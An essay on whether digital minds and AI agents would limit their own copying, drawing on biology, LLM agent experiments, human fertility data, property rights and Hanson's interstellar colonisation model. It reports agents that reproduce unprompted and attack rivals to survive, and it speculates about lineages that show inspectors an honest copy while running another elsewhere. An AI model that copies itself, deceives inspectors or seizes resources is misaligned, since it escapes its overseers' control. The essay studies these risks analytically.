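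Relatedness also affects how much restraint workers show without policing. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* reports a strong association between monogamous mothers and offspring that make sacrifices for their brothers and sisters. Closely related workers have more reason to restrain themselves, so colonies of less related workers have to rely more on policing.

Exact copies would be more closely related than any of these insects. As long as their values didn't drift apart, they would have no reason to prefer their own copies to another member's. A superorganism like Shulman's could therefore limit its numbers with very little policing, which it would need only for efficiency, to catch members whose aims had changed. But insect workers hold back from breeding for the sake of their own queen's offspring. A hive whose workers never lay eggs still produces as many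 new queens and males as it can, and it competes with neighbouring hives.

### Replicators that throw things away

Selection can also strip a replicator of everything that doesn't help it to multiply. Kaj Sotala warns of this in *Technology will destroy human nature*, citing a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put a strand of RNA from a virus, about 4,500 units long, in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. Shorter strands copied faster, and by Sotala's account only 220 units remained after 74 generations. The strand no longer carried the instructions for a protein coat, for example, because it never had to leave the dish and infect anything.

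Sotala fears that uploads might lose their enjoyment of art and friendship, or even their consciousness, in the same way. The comparison is good in one respect, because a trait that uses resources and brings in none is at risk. But Spiegelman supplied the RNA's materials, whereas a digital mind that has to earn its hardware rent can't shed its skills, its judgement or whatever keeps it motivated. If someone paid the rent for every copy regardless of what it did, digital minds would be most like the RNA, since the best strategy would then be to become as small and easy to copy as the rules allowed.

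The same happened with computer programs. In the 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. A reader of Sotala's essay recalled that Ray's carefully written first program soon shrank, then shrank further as parasites evolved. These were short programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. They did well only while there were enough complete programs to exploit.

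Ray wrote his first replicator by hand, but in *Computational Life* (2024), self-copying programs arose from random code. These programs were much simpler than a mind that decides to copy itself, but the result suggests that a large, poorly supervised computing system might eventually contain programs that copy themselves freely, even if every program its owners installed was restrained.

### AI agents that can have offspring

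In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, control simple creatures on a 30-by-30 grid. Each creature used 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put, gained 50 when it found food, and died when its energy ran out. It could use 150 units to produce another creature. The instructions listed reproduction among the possible actions but set no goals.

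With plenty of food and no way to attack or share, the creatures reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps with hardly any deaths. Most reproduced soon after they had enough reserves to do so, though a substantial minority built up more first. The researchers used only GPT-4o-mini for this test because they had to pay for every decision by every creature and couldn't afford unlimited growth with the other models. In later runs they capped the population at 60.

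The experiment shows that a language model may choose to reproduce when given the option. It is weaker evidence about whether restraint can survive, because food was plentiful and the creatures had little reason to hold back. Every creature also ran on the same model with the same basic instructions, and the researchers didn't measure whether offspring resembled their parents in how long they saved before reproducing. If there was no such resemblance, selection couldn't have made restraint more or less common. And when food became scarce enough for restraint to matter, the cap was already in place, so the researchers were imposing restraint themselves.

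Masumori and Ikegami also put two creatures side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Creatures controlled by GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and those controlled by two Gemini models attacked in half. Those controlled by Claude-3.5-Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each model probably had only six trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. The argument about copying requires stable, inherited values, and what the researchers call survival instincts don't qualify, because one added sentence largely removed them.

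### AI agents that share a fishery

Other researchers have tested whether AI agents can avoid depleting a shared resource. These agents don't reproduce, so the tests cover only one part of restraint in copying, which is using resources sparingly. The best-known test is GovSim, a simulation from 2024. Under the rules described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), several agents share a pool of up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake, for at most 12 rounds. In each round, every agent says how much it will take. The remainder doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5.

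With five agents, each can take 10 units every round indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the pool grows back to only 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and the agents empty it in the third. Each ends up with about 32 units, instead of the 120 it could have collected by taking 10 in each of 12 rounds.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models from 2024 kept the resource going in this test, and that most failures happened because the models did not work out the long-term effects of what they took. Larger commercial models survived more often, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which surveys later experiments, reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation. An agent that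 understands the fishery better may also see more clearly what it can gain by cheating.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing selection in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three newer but small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games, some for a user who cared about the group and some for a selfish one. The models then turned each strategy into a program. In one game, players harvest a shared stock, and each can take a restrained amount or twice as much.

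The researchers simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. After each set of games, every user looked at another user picked at random and sometimes copied that user's choices, more often if that user had earned more. A few choices also changed at random. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations, and the researchers repeated it 100 times for each game and group size.

| Game | Group size | Users with the collective attitude | Welfare, as a share of the possible range |
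|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stock | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared stock | 64 | 19% | 15% |
| Paying into a common fund | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Paying into a common fund | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Preventing a disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, as Wynne-Edwards might have. If half of all users have the collective attitude, about one in 16 randomly chosen groups of four will consist entirely of such users and do very well. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

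Small groups also make greed less attractive, because the greedy player bears a good part of the damage itself. In the shared-stock game, if one player in a group of four takes double from a full stock, the stock next round is 16% smaller. In a group of 64, it is less than 1% smaller.

The 91% figure partly reflects the influence of one model, though. About 84% of users in that case ended up with Gemini, and nearly half of those chose its selfish strategies. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even its collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured higher earnings, although larger groups remained riskier throughout. The researchers offer the results as a guide to where such pressures lead, not as a prediction of what real users will do.

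### Agents that pass laws

The players in those games couldn't talk to each other. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents discuss the problem and make binding rules. Five agents shared a fishery based on GovSim's, and each needed 7 fish a round to survive. They could write laws as short computer programs, see a report of what each law would do, and vote. A law that won a majority took effect automatically and stayed in force.

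When the lake could support 50 fish a round and the agents needed only 35, no agents starved in 75% of the runs where they could make laws, compared with 52.5% of the runs where they couldn't. This improvement is promising but not firmly established, because there were only 40 runs of each kind, drawn from eight models, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for making six comparisons.

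Laws hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could support only 28 fish a round, enough for exactly four agents. The group could have survived by removing one member early, but only 2.5% of runs ended without starvation. Agents often proposed laws to remove members and then voted them down. Over all the ordinary runs, catch limits passed 35% of the time, while laws whose report named a member to be removed passed 1.6% of the time. Many of the proposals would also have removed too many members. In the harshest setting, 91 of the 118 that named victims would have removed at least two.

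Two changes raised the survival rate in that setting to 27.5%. One was letting the models reason longer, after which they removed members more often. The other was giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, which nearly all of the successful groups shared out to keep all five members. Putting one agent in charge raised the rate to only 15%, an increase Rehm couldn't clearly distinguish from chance.

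Agents were much more likely to pass a law that would remove one of them when they didn't know who it would be. Rehm took one law from a run and varied when the removal would happen. The law passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the report named the agent, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and nobody knew whom it would affect. Most voters understood the delayed law, since two-thirds of them mentioned the removal when they explained their votes.

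This result is mildly encouraging for limits on copying. If digital minds adopt a limit early, it applies to copies that don't exist yet, so none of the minds voting on it would be switched off. If they wait until there are too many minds for the available power, some will have to be switched off. Groups that removed a member earlier also did better, although the numbers are tiny. All seven groups that first removed a member within the first three rounds survived without starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. Rehm warns that groups able to act early may have been healthier anyway.

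But once a law passed, the program applied it to every agent, and no agent could disobey it or leave the lake. Rehm therefore tested whether agents would choose a limit when enforcement was certain and universal, as it would be under a singleton. The experiment did not test what would happen if a lineage voted against the limit and went on copying somewhere else.

The agents' willingness to make sacrifices was also easy to change. Under the harshest conditions in another test, they voted for their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about their duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. In AI systems of this kind, whoever writes the instructions has more influence over restraint than any of the model's own values.

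### How much of this carries over to digital minds?

In the experiments with living things, restraint lasted where populations were divided and patches with greedy members died out, where relatives kept the benefits among themselves, or where nestmates destroyed the eggs of cheats. The AI experiments fit this pattern loosely. Small groups did better than large ones, and binding rules seemed to help as long as there was enough for everybody.

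Digital minds on a shared network would resemble the viruses that could travel to any well. A saved mind can cross the world in seconds, and a lineage that has driven down wages in one trade or country can send copies to another. Separation would protect restraint only if places were hard to reach, such as different stars, or if governments or hardware owners blocked copies from moving between them.

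Division might not help even then. The greedy viruses lost because their patches collapsed, and we have no strong reason to expect a free-copying economy to collapse. In the contract lawyer example, total output rose even as wages fell, so a country full of poorly paid copies could be richer and stronger than its restrained neighbour. Selection between groups would then favour free copying too, as Bostrom argued about competing powers. It would favour restraint only where too many copies left the whole group with less, as when a family of copies floods its own market.

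Unlike bacteria, digital minds could foresee this. The early GovSim runs failed partly because the agents lacked foresight, and such failures should become rarer as models improve. But foresight alone doesn't remove the reason to cheat, because a lineage that foresees the fall in wages may decide to make its copies before the others do.

Restraint could do better if digital minds bargain, especially if they can read one another's code. A virus can't check whether another virus copies freely before sharing a well with it, and the players in the simulation by Willis and colleagues saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. A digital mind could offer to limit its copies only if the other mind's code contained the same limit. Each could then hold back without being exploited, because its offer would not apply to a mind whose code lacked the limit.

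This works only if the displayed code is the code that actually runs, and if somebody can tell what it will do. Modern AI models are huge tables of numbers, and predicting what they will do from those numbers is far harder than reading Rehm's short laws. A lineage might also show inspectors an honest copy and keep another elsewhere, so checks would have to cover the hardware as well as the mind.

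A lineage with no interest in the deal or in profit could flood a line of work with copies of itself even if everyone could read its code. The others could refuse to trade with it, lend to it or sell it chips, but whether that stopped it would depend on how much it needed them.

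## Does human family size bear the argument out?

Hardin, Hanson and Bostrom all reasoned partly from human families, where the argument at first seems to fail. Most couples in rich countries could raise many more children than they have, and welfare programmes would look after any they couldn't support. Bostrom pointed out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much as he could to sperm banks, but hardly anybody does.

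Hanson called low fertility a "temporary aberration". He thought inherited values had not had time to adjust to the modern world, which is only about a dozen generations old. Bostrom also thought low fertility was temporary. He suggested that people's instincts might adapt to modern conditions, or that beliefs favouring large families might spread faster than genes could. For fertility to rise again in any of these ways, people with small families must actually leave fewer descendants, and family size must pass from parents to children strongly enough to outweigh whatever keeps lowering it.

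Small families could instead be a long-term strategy, like the small clutches of Lack's birds. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and the grandchildren might use that advantage to have large families. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that the descendants of small families were better off but not more numerous. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviewed the evolutionary explanations and also found no evidence that small families catch up in number of descendants later. On this point Hanson and Bostrom seem to be right.

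### How strongly does family size run in families?

The link between parents' and children's family sizes is weak but widespread. In *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, Murphy (2013) compared how many siblings and how many children people had, using surveys from 28 countries. The median correlation was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Each extra sibling was associated with about 4% more children, or 3% after Murphy adjusted for education and, in some surveys, churchgoing.

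In the largest set of surveys, only children went on to have 1.50 children on average, while people with five or more siblings had 2.23, nearly 50% more. But the people with five or more siblings came from families of at least six children, so most of the difference in family size disappeared in one generation.

Genes may explain part of the link. Heritability is the fraction of a trait's variation in a population that is due to genetic differences. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher found that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had. Since a daughter gets half of her genes from her mother, he roughly doubled the figure and put heritability at 0.4. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that modern estimates mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

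The heritability of family size also seems to have risen when birth rates fell. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, twin studies put it near zero before the move to smaller families and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Charles Galton Darwin expected roughly this in 1953, when he argued that differences in how much people want children would start to matter once contraception gave them a choice.

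The genetic estimates are open to dispute. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015) point out in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* that twin studies leave out only children and usually assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of other twins. In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, a study of 8,456 pairs of siblings, an apparent heritability of 0.137 fell to zero once the researchers accounted for the effects of a shared family. Icelanders with more siblings also had slightly fewer children, the opposite of Murphy's pattern.

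Selection can work through upbringing as well as genes, so the argument doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. But the influence of upbringing can weaken quickly. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, the link between women's family size and their parents' was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Murphy found no such weakening across the countries he studied, though the link seemed to have stopped growing stronger.

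### The Hutterites, and the children who leave

Hanson and Bostrom both pointed to the Hutterites, a religious group whose women averaged nine children. Bostrom's source was a 1953 study, so the figure shows how many children a group can have, not how many Hutterites have now. Ordinary religious differences are much smaller. For example, Bostrom cited a finding that Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive success than women of other religions.

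If each woman in a group has nine children, half of them daughters, and every daughter has as many, the group grows 4.5-fold each generation. Starting from one person in 10,000, it would match an otherwise constant population in just over six generations, or about 185 years. Actual growth would be slower, because some daughters die young, never marry or leave the group. Neither Hanson nor Bostrom gave a figure for how many leave.

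To calculate the effect of leaving, suppose a group has 1,000 women in a population of a million, and each has three daughters who reach adulthood. Everybody else has an average of 0.8 daughters. Those who leave the group have families the same size as everybody else's, and nobody joins.

| Daughters who leave | Members after 6 generations | Everyone else after 6 | Members after 10 | Everyone else after 10 |
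|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729,000 | 262,000 | 59 million | 107,000 |
| One in three | 64,000 | 315,000 | 1,024,000 | 961,000 |
| Seven in ten | 531 | 268,000 | 349 | 112,000 |

If one daughter in three leaves, the group still becomes the majority, but it takes about 300 years instead of 180. Meanwhile, the whole population shrinks to 379,000 before growing again. A long decline can therefore happen even while selection favors large families, so two centuries of falling birth rates aren't enough on their own to refute the argument.

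If seven in ten leave, the group loses about two-thirds of its members over ten generations. But its share of the population triples, from 0.1% to 0.3%, because everyone else declines faster.

A group grows only if the daughters who stay outnumber their mothers. The Hutterites in the example have 4.5 daughters per woman, so they could lose more than three-quarters of their daughters and still grow. A group with 1.2 daughters per woman would stop growing if one in six left.

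Both numbers have been worsening for religious Americans, a far looser group than the Hutterites. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg et al., 2022) reports that the share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Religious women had more children than others throughout, so the fall suggests that many of their children left. Family size also fell. Among both religious and non-religious women, those born in the 1970s had on average about a fifth fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s.

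Closed groups may preserve their members' habits better. In Colleran's example, the norms of the Old Order Anabaptists in the United States block changes in family size but allow useful technology. A girl who meets few people with small families has few to imitate. Such groups differ from their neighbours much more consistently than their members differ from each other. Murphy reports that the correlation in family size between generations was under 0.1 among Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, but 0.31 for sons and 0.23 for daughters among the Hutterites.

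### Why the population models disagree

Researchers who accept that family size runs in families still disagree about whether this will make populations grow again. United Nations forecasts have assumed that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

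Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is heritability, and θ is the size of the family in which the average child grows up. θ is larger than f because, in θ, each family counts once for every child in it. If one woman has no children and another has four, f is two, but every child grows up in a family of four, so θ is four.

Collins and Page assumed that family sizes vary randomly around the average, following a Poisson distribution, for which θ is always exactly one child more than f. With h² set at 0.3, fertility must rise by 0.3 children per generation, or one child per century, whatever level it starts from. For the whole world, where many countries' birth rates are still falling, they projected 2.21 children per woman at the end of this century instead of 1.82. Replacement, the level at which a population eventually stops growing or shrinking, is about 2.1. Their projected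 world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

Nothing in the equation can stop fertility from rising. Arenberg and colleagues object that it implies continually rising fertility in rich countries, which has not happened for half a century. Collins and Page acknowledged that they had left out any new influence that might lower birth rates, such as virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people spend time together.

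New influences of this kind are central to the model in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014). As Colleran explains it, people inherit a preference from their parents but learn a way of life from anyone they observe. At the start, 80% would prefer a way of life with few children but have not yet seen one. Once it appears, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. The other 20% keep having large families and their children inherit their preference, so fertility eventually recovers.

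In a second version, people can have several preferences that affect family size, inheritance is less exact, and new ways of life keep appearing. Fertility can then stay low, because a family line that kept having many children despite one new way of life may have fewer when the next appears. Which version applies depends on whether societies invent reasons to have few children faster than selection can make people resistant to them.

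Arenberg and colleagues show that fertility can stay low even without new inventions. In their example, women of a high-fertility type have an average of 1.2 daughters and women of a low-fertility type have 0.33. In each generation, 20% of the high type's daughters switch to the low type, and 25% of the low type's daughters switch to the high type. The high type settles at about three-quarters of the population, which still shrinks by a little over 1% per generation. Anyone who surveyed these women would find that fertility ran strongly in families and might wrongly predict that the population would grow.

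The models differ mainly in what they assume about children who don't take after their parents. In Collins and Page's equation, these children's fertility moves towards the current average, which large families keep raising. In Arenberg and colleagues' model, a fixed fraction of them join a type whose low fertility never changes. Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that the high-fertility type will stay above replacement. In survey data from 48 countries, most of them developing, the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in all but two. In India it was falling in all 16 groups defined by region, religion, education and whether women lived in towns.

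Arenberg and colleagues claim only that renewed growth isn't guaranteed, and they have shown this. They accept that a group with many children and few who leave could still change the outcome. One such group might be enough, and selection would favour it over groups whose children leave. Hanson argued similarly in 1994 that if people differ in how readily they accept values from outside the family, and pass this trait on to their children, resistance to outside influence should spread too.

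He later became less confident that this would happen soon. In Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he noted that selection had not visibly reversed the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires, or the last few centuries of falling fertility, and he found it suspicious that it would do so now. A coauthor of the heritability paper replied that anyone who expects a lasting decline has to explain how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates with every generation. Survey evidence so far suggests a modest effect that can work in either direction. Vogl's *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* used data from 40 developing countries in the second half of the twentieth century. In his account, changes in how closely daughters' family sizes resemble their mothers' first help fertility to fall and later slow the decline.

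### From children to copies

The human evidence supports the early premises of the argument about copying. People differ in how many children they want, their children partly take after them, and some small groups have grown very fast. The evidence doesn't support the claim that incomes must fall, because incomes rose over the same two centuries. It also can't show how fast free copiers would gain share, since the numbers that determine this would be different for software.

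The reasons people have small families mostly don't apply to copies either. One leading explanation, according to Colleran, is that modern economies reward education, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Raising children also takes time that a parent could spend on study or a career. A copy needs no schooling and takes none of its original's time, though somebody has to pay for its hardware. Low human fertility is therefore weak evidence that digital minds would choose to make few copies.

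Human children spend years with teachers and friends, and many then decide differently from their parents. Copies also skip those years, so a lineage starts in the top row of the table, where nobody leaves. Members may still change their minds later, but a lineage that doubles every month can make many more copies before they do.

The length of a generation makes an even larger difference. In Collins and Page's equation, average family size increases by 0.3 children in 30 years. If inheritance were exact and a generation took a month, the same equation would add one offspring to the average every month, which is 1,200 times as fast. That pace could last only while inherited differences remained for selection to act on.

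The reply from human fertility most likely to carry over to digital minds is that new ways of life keep appearing. Very fast digital minds could live through centuries of cultural change in a few months, so they might keep finding new reasons to limit their copying as quickly as the free copiers multiplied. But the free copiers would have to accept each new reason too, and the lineages that ignored it would supply most of the next generation.

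## What do those who hold back lose if their property is safe?

A lineage that limits its copying may keep everything it started with, even if free copiers supply most of every new generation. Bostrom distinguished two senses in which more competitive minds could outcompete it. In the sense familiar from biology, they gradually take over the resources it lives on until it dies out. In the other sense, it survives, perhaps without shrinking, but makes up a smaller share of the population. A family that has farmed the same fields since 1800 while a city grew up around it has been outcompeted only in the second sense.

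Hanson forecast that people who resist copying would become a "rich but marginalized lineage." They would also lose only in the second sense, and he didn't think their fate sounded so bad. Those who uploaded without multiplying could become effectively immortal, since an upload can keep backups.

### Living on capital

Suppose a lineage owns $1 million of shares in firms that build and rent out hardware. The economy doubles every year, and each dollar invested earns another dollar a year. The lineage spends its whole income of $1 million a year, while everybody else reinvests everything. After ten years it still has its $1 million and the same income, but everybody else is 1,024 times as rich as they were at the start. If the lineage began with 1% of the world's wealth, it now has about 0.001%.

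A lineage that limits its copying may not feel any poorer. If its members want things that factories can make in any quantity, their income probably buys more than it used to. But for anything in fixed supply, such as a site next to a power station, they have to bid against neighbours who are a thousand times richer than before, so they can end up with less electricity even if their income in dollars stays the same.

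What the lineage owns therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that the owners of land and energy always receive 5% of the world's income, and that the lineage owns 1% of the land and energy instead of shares. It then receives 0.05% of the world's income however large the economy becomes, even if it spends all the rent. Its property rises in price as the economy grows, and by not selling, the lineage in effect saves that gain. This stops working if somebody opens up a great deal of new land, for example in space.

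Computers are a poor source of income. In Hanson's model, a $10,000 computer earns $4,000 a year, but roughly $3,500 of that only offsets the fall in its price, so the true income is about $500.

Hanson also pointed out that interest rates look different to minds that run at different speeds. If a fast upload experiences 100 years in each calendar year, an investment that doubles in a calendar year grows by only 0.7% in each year the upload experiences. Slower minds should therefore be much more tempted to save. A restrained lineage could benefit from this by running its members slowly, which needs less hardware, or by storing most of them as saved states for a few years and restarting them once it was richer.

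The lineage also has to stop its own members from dividing up the estate. A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib objected that artificial wombs might one day let humans multiply quickly too. The reader argued that somebody would eventually want to do this and would pass that desire on, so the owners' descendants would end up poor as well.

How far that objection applies depends on how the lineage's members own their property. If 1,000 members share one estate that pays everyone an equal allowance, a member who makes copies takes income from all the others. But if each member owns a thousandth of the estate outright, a member who makes 999 copies shares only its own thousandth with them, and the other 999 original members lose nothing. Those who hold back therefore need their property protected from other members of their lineage as well as from outsiders.

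### How safe is a shrinking minority?

Bostrom doubted that restrained minds could keep their property for ever. He thought more competitive minds might rob them in a coup or a string of small attacks, or persuade governments to pass laws that favoured the competitive. The restrained could steal too, but he expected them to be less productive, so on balance they would lose property.

Free copiers could also take property legally, without violence, and their growing share of the vote makes this look easy. If a lineage of 1,000 minds that holds back lives among 99,000 that copy freely, it has 1% of the votes. After the others have doubled ten times, it has about one vote in 100,000. Hanson thought that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes once people could copy themselves, but he didn't say what should replace it. If every copy can vote, a legislature with the power to pass Hanson's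 tax on copies could also tax land or idle capital at whatever rate the free copiers like.

Hanson responded to the fear of a violent takeover by noting that most societies already contain groups that could seize everything if they acted together. Children could refuse to pay for their parents' pensions, or short people could kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because a short person who joined in would have to wonder whether another group, such as blond people, would be killed next, and partly because some of their close friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between masters and slaves. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and use the same banks and lenders. He thought it unwise to banish them to space or the seas, or to treat them as property.

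This is a good argument for minds that mix with everybody else. It is weaker for a lineage that lives off its property, doesn't work and runs slowly. Such a lineage may have hardly any friends among minds that live a century for each of its years, so it looks more like a segregated class than a tall neighbour. Governments have practical reasons to treat people well when they need them as workers or might need them as soldiers. An owner who just collects returns can offer governments taxes, but they may conclude that they could take the whole estate instead.

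The free copiers would have reasons to leave this property alone. They borrow to buy hardware, and lenders become nervous when a government seizes property. They might also gain little from seizing it. The lineage that lived on its shares for ten years has 0.001% of the world's wealth, so confiscating all of it would make everybody else richer by one part in 100,000. The landowning lineage is a more tempting target, because its rents keep pace with the economy while its numbers dwindle, so the property that best preserves a lineage's share of wealth is probably also the hardest to defend politically.

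Caplan's readers were sceptical. One expected the transition to a society of a few rich humans and many robots to be politically difficult, and another thought it "optimistic at best" to expect capital to save the humans. Neither they nor Hanson had direct evidence, since no society has yet had a class of property owners living alongside a population that doubled every year.

Bostrom raised the danger of theft, but he did not think restrained minds were bound to lose an open war. He thought each side would probably include both restrained minds and their competitors. When two species of plants or animals compete for the same resources, the less efficient one is likely to die out, but digital minds can bargain. They might even be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove it by letting their partners scan their minds. Some restrained lineages could then negotiate good terms with the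 coalition that went on to win, and their property would be permanently safe because no member could later change sides.

Bostrom called this a risky detour, on which many would die. It also requires restrained lineages to have something to offer when the bargaining starts. A lineage with a tenth of the world's wealth is a useful ally, but one with a hundred-thousandth may have to rely on charity. So even a lineage that doesn't care about its share for its own sake has a reason to make such agreements early.

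Value drift can shrink the estate without any theft. Suppose every member owns an equal share, and each year 1% of the remaining members lose interest in restraint and leave with their property. If nobody joins, the remaining members still own 90% of the original estate after ten years, but only 37% after a century. If instead 1% leave per year of experience, and members experience 100 years in each calendar year, the remaining members' share falls to 37% in one calendar year. Running more slowly helps here too, as do the safeguards against drift that Bostrom proposed.

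Bostrom also worried about who would pay to keep a way of life going. A million people might all want minds that enjoy art and friendship to exist in the far future. But each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so such minds disappear although everyone wanted them to survive. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that others will preserve what they value, but less of one for a lineage that pays for its own members' lives because they enjoy living them.

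### Resources that nobody owns yet

Even if none of this happened and the restrained kept all their property, Bostrom thought the outcome would be a disaster, because strict property rights would protect only what they already owned. They might claim some new territory, but the opportunities would run out because more efficient competitors would get there first.

Elsewhere in the same paper, he acknowledged that competitors who reduce the restrained minds' share could still benefit them on balance if they also increased total resources. His example was robots that own property but have no feelings.

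The two passages are consistent if we measure loss against what the restrained would otherwise have had. Suppose a restrained lineage owns ten star systems, and 1,000 others are unclaimed. If it could never have reached the others, it loses nothing when somebody else settles them, though its share of all settled systems falls from 100% to about 1%. It may even gain by trading with the settlers. If it would eventually have settled 500 of them, it loses those 500, even though nobody has stolen from it. How bad that loss is depends on what the new owners do with the systems.

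In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how a race for unclaimed stars would affect the racers. Colonists at one star build seeds, which are craft able to found a new colony, and launch them at other stars. Whoever lands first keeps the star, because a claim seems hard to enforce against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson also assumed that colonists have different preferences, are free to act on them, and have been expanding long enough for selection to determine which of them lead the expansion.

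The colonists in front will be those with the highest average speed, counting the years they spend at each star as well as the years in flight. If seeds travel a distance x to the next star and a new generation begins every T years, the winning strategy is to

maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

where G is the average number of one colony's seeds that survive to found another colony. If G were below 1, the colonies in front would die out. It can't normally stay above 1 either, because a group with survivors to spare could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther, and would pull ahead of the rest. However many seeds a colony launches, then, only one of them on average succeeds.

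This makes tough seeds very valuable. If a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of surviving the trip, one that is twice as tough has one chance in a million, and one that is twice as tough again has one chance in a thousand. A thousand of the toughest seeds would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

It also leaves no room for luxuries. Suppose a colony needs ten years to build its seeds, which then fly ten light-years at half the speed of light. Each generation takes 30 years, so the frontier advances at a third of the speed of light. A second group does the same but spends an extra year at each star making art. After 100,000 years, the first group has travelled about 33,300 light-years and the second about 32,300. The second group is more than 100 stars behind, and every good star ahead of it is already taken.

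Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns up the kindling but leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind keep chasing the frontier, because they have inherited the preferences of ancestors who won by hurrying. They use up whatever will quickly yield more seeds, then leave.

Resources that the fastest colonists leave behind might matter to restrained lineages. A project that takes too long to pay off, such as collecting most of a star's light, is no use to colonists who are racing to expand. Hanson noted that a slower wave of colonists could follow the first and live on what it had left, but he didn't study these slower waves in detail. A restrained lineage would also have to hope that no slightly less patient group got there first.

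The race also might not start for a long time. In two versions of his model, Hanson found that colonists who want to win should stay at home until growth there slows down. If the home economy doubles every year, a colony that waits one more year can launch twice as many seeds. A lineage therefore doesn't fall behind just because it doesn't leave early. Its success depends on how much of the economy it owns when the launches begin. At that growth rate, a lineage that lived on its returns for ten years could launch only about a thousandth of the seeds it could have sent if it had kept its share.

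All this is theory, and astronomy can do little to test it. Hanson built the model partly to explain why the sky looks empty. One survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that matter around them was intercepting less than 1% of their light. He argued that a wave of alien colonists could have passed through long ago and left such resources unused. But astronomers would see the same thing if no wave had ever existed, which is the simpler explanation. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a later and less technical version, gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

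### Competing now and enjoying later

A lineage can grow as fast as its rivals while there is still something to gain, then use what it has gained to live well.

If the lineage with $1 million instead spends only 1% of its income each year, its members have $10,000 to enjoy in the first year rather than $1 million. In the eighth year they have $1.2 million to enjoy, more than if they had spent all their income from the start. Total spending over ten years is almost the same under both plans, $9.8 million against $10 million, but the patient lineage finishes with $974 million and has kept 95% of its original share.

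Those who hold back could lose even less in a race for the stars. A seed that can build a factory out of bare rock must already carry a huge set of instructions, so telling its descendants to stop racing once nothing is left to claim, and then to live well, would take very little extra space. If this delayed each generation by a day, the lineage in the example with 30-year generations would be about three light-years behind after 100,000 years, less than the distance between one star and the next. Luck would probably matter more, since seeds will hit dust and some regions have fewer stars.

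Hanson came to a similar view of the stars behind the frontier. In his 1998 model he treated colonists who stayed behind as too few to affect his main results, but in 2008 he gave them much more weight. He wrote that a lineage could remain competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverted a tiny fraction of its resources at stars far behind the frontier. A few settlers left at each star, or even at a few rare ones, would soon fill the region, and those who settled down earlier could claim more of the abandoned stars.

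These settlers could also expect to keep what they had. Hanson assumed that travel between stars takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed colony would use up more than it gained. Somebody might be able to destroy a colony from a distance, but would gain no resources. A region would therefore still belong to whichever racers had left settlers there, long after the frontier had passed. Selection only weakly penalises racers for leaving settlers, so Hanson thought the settlers could live in almost any way.

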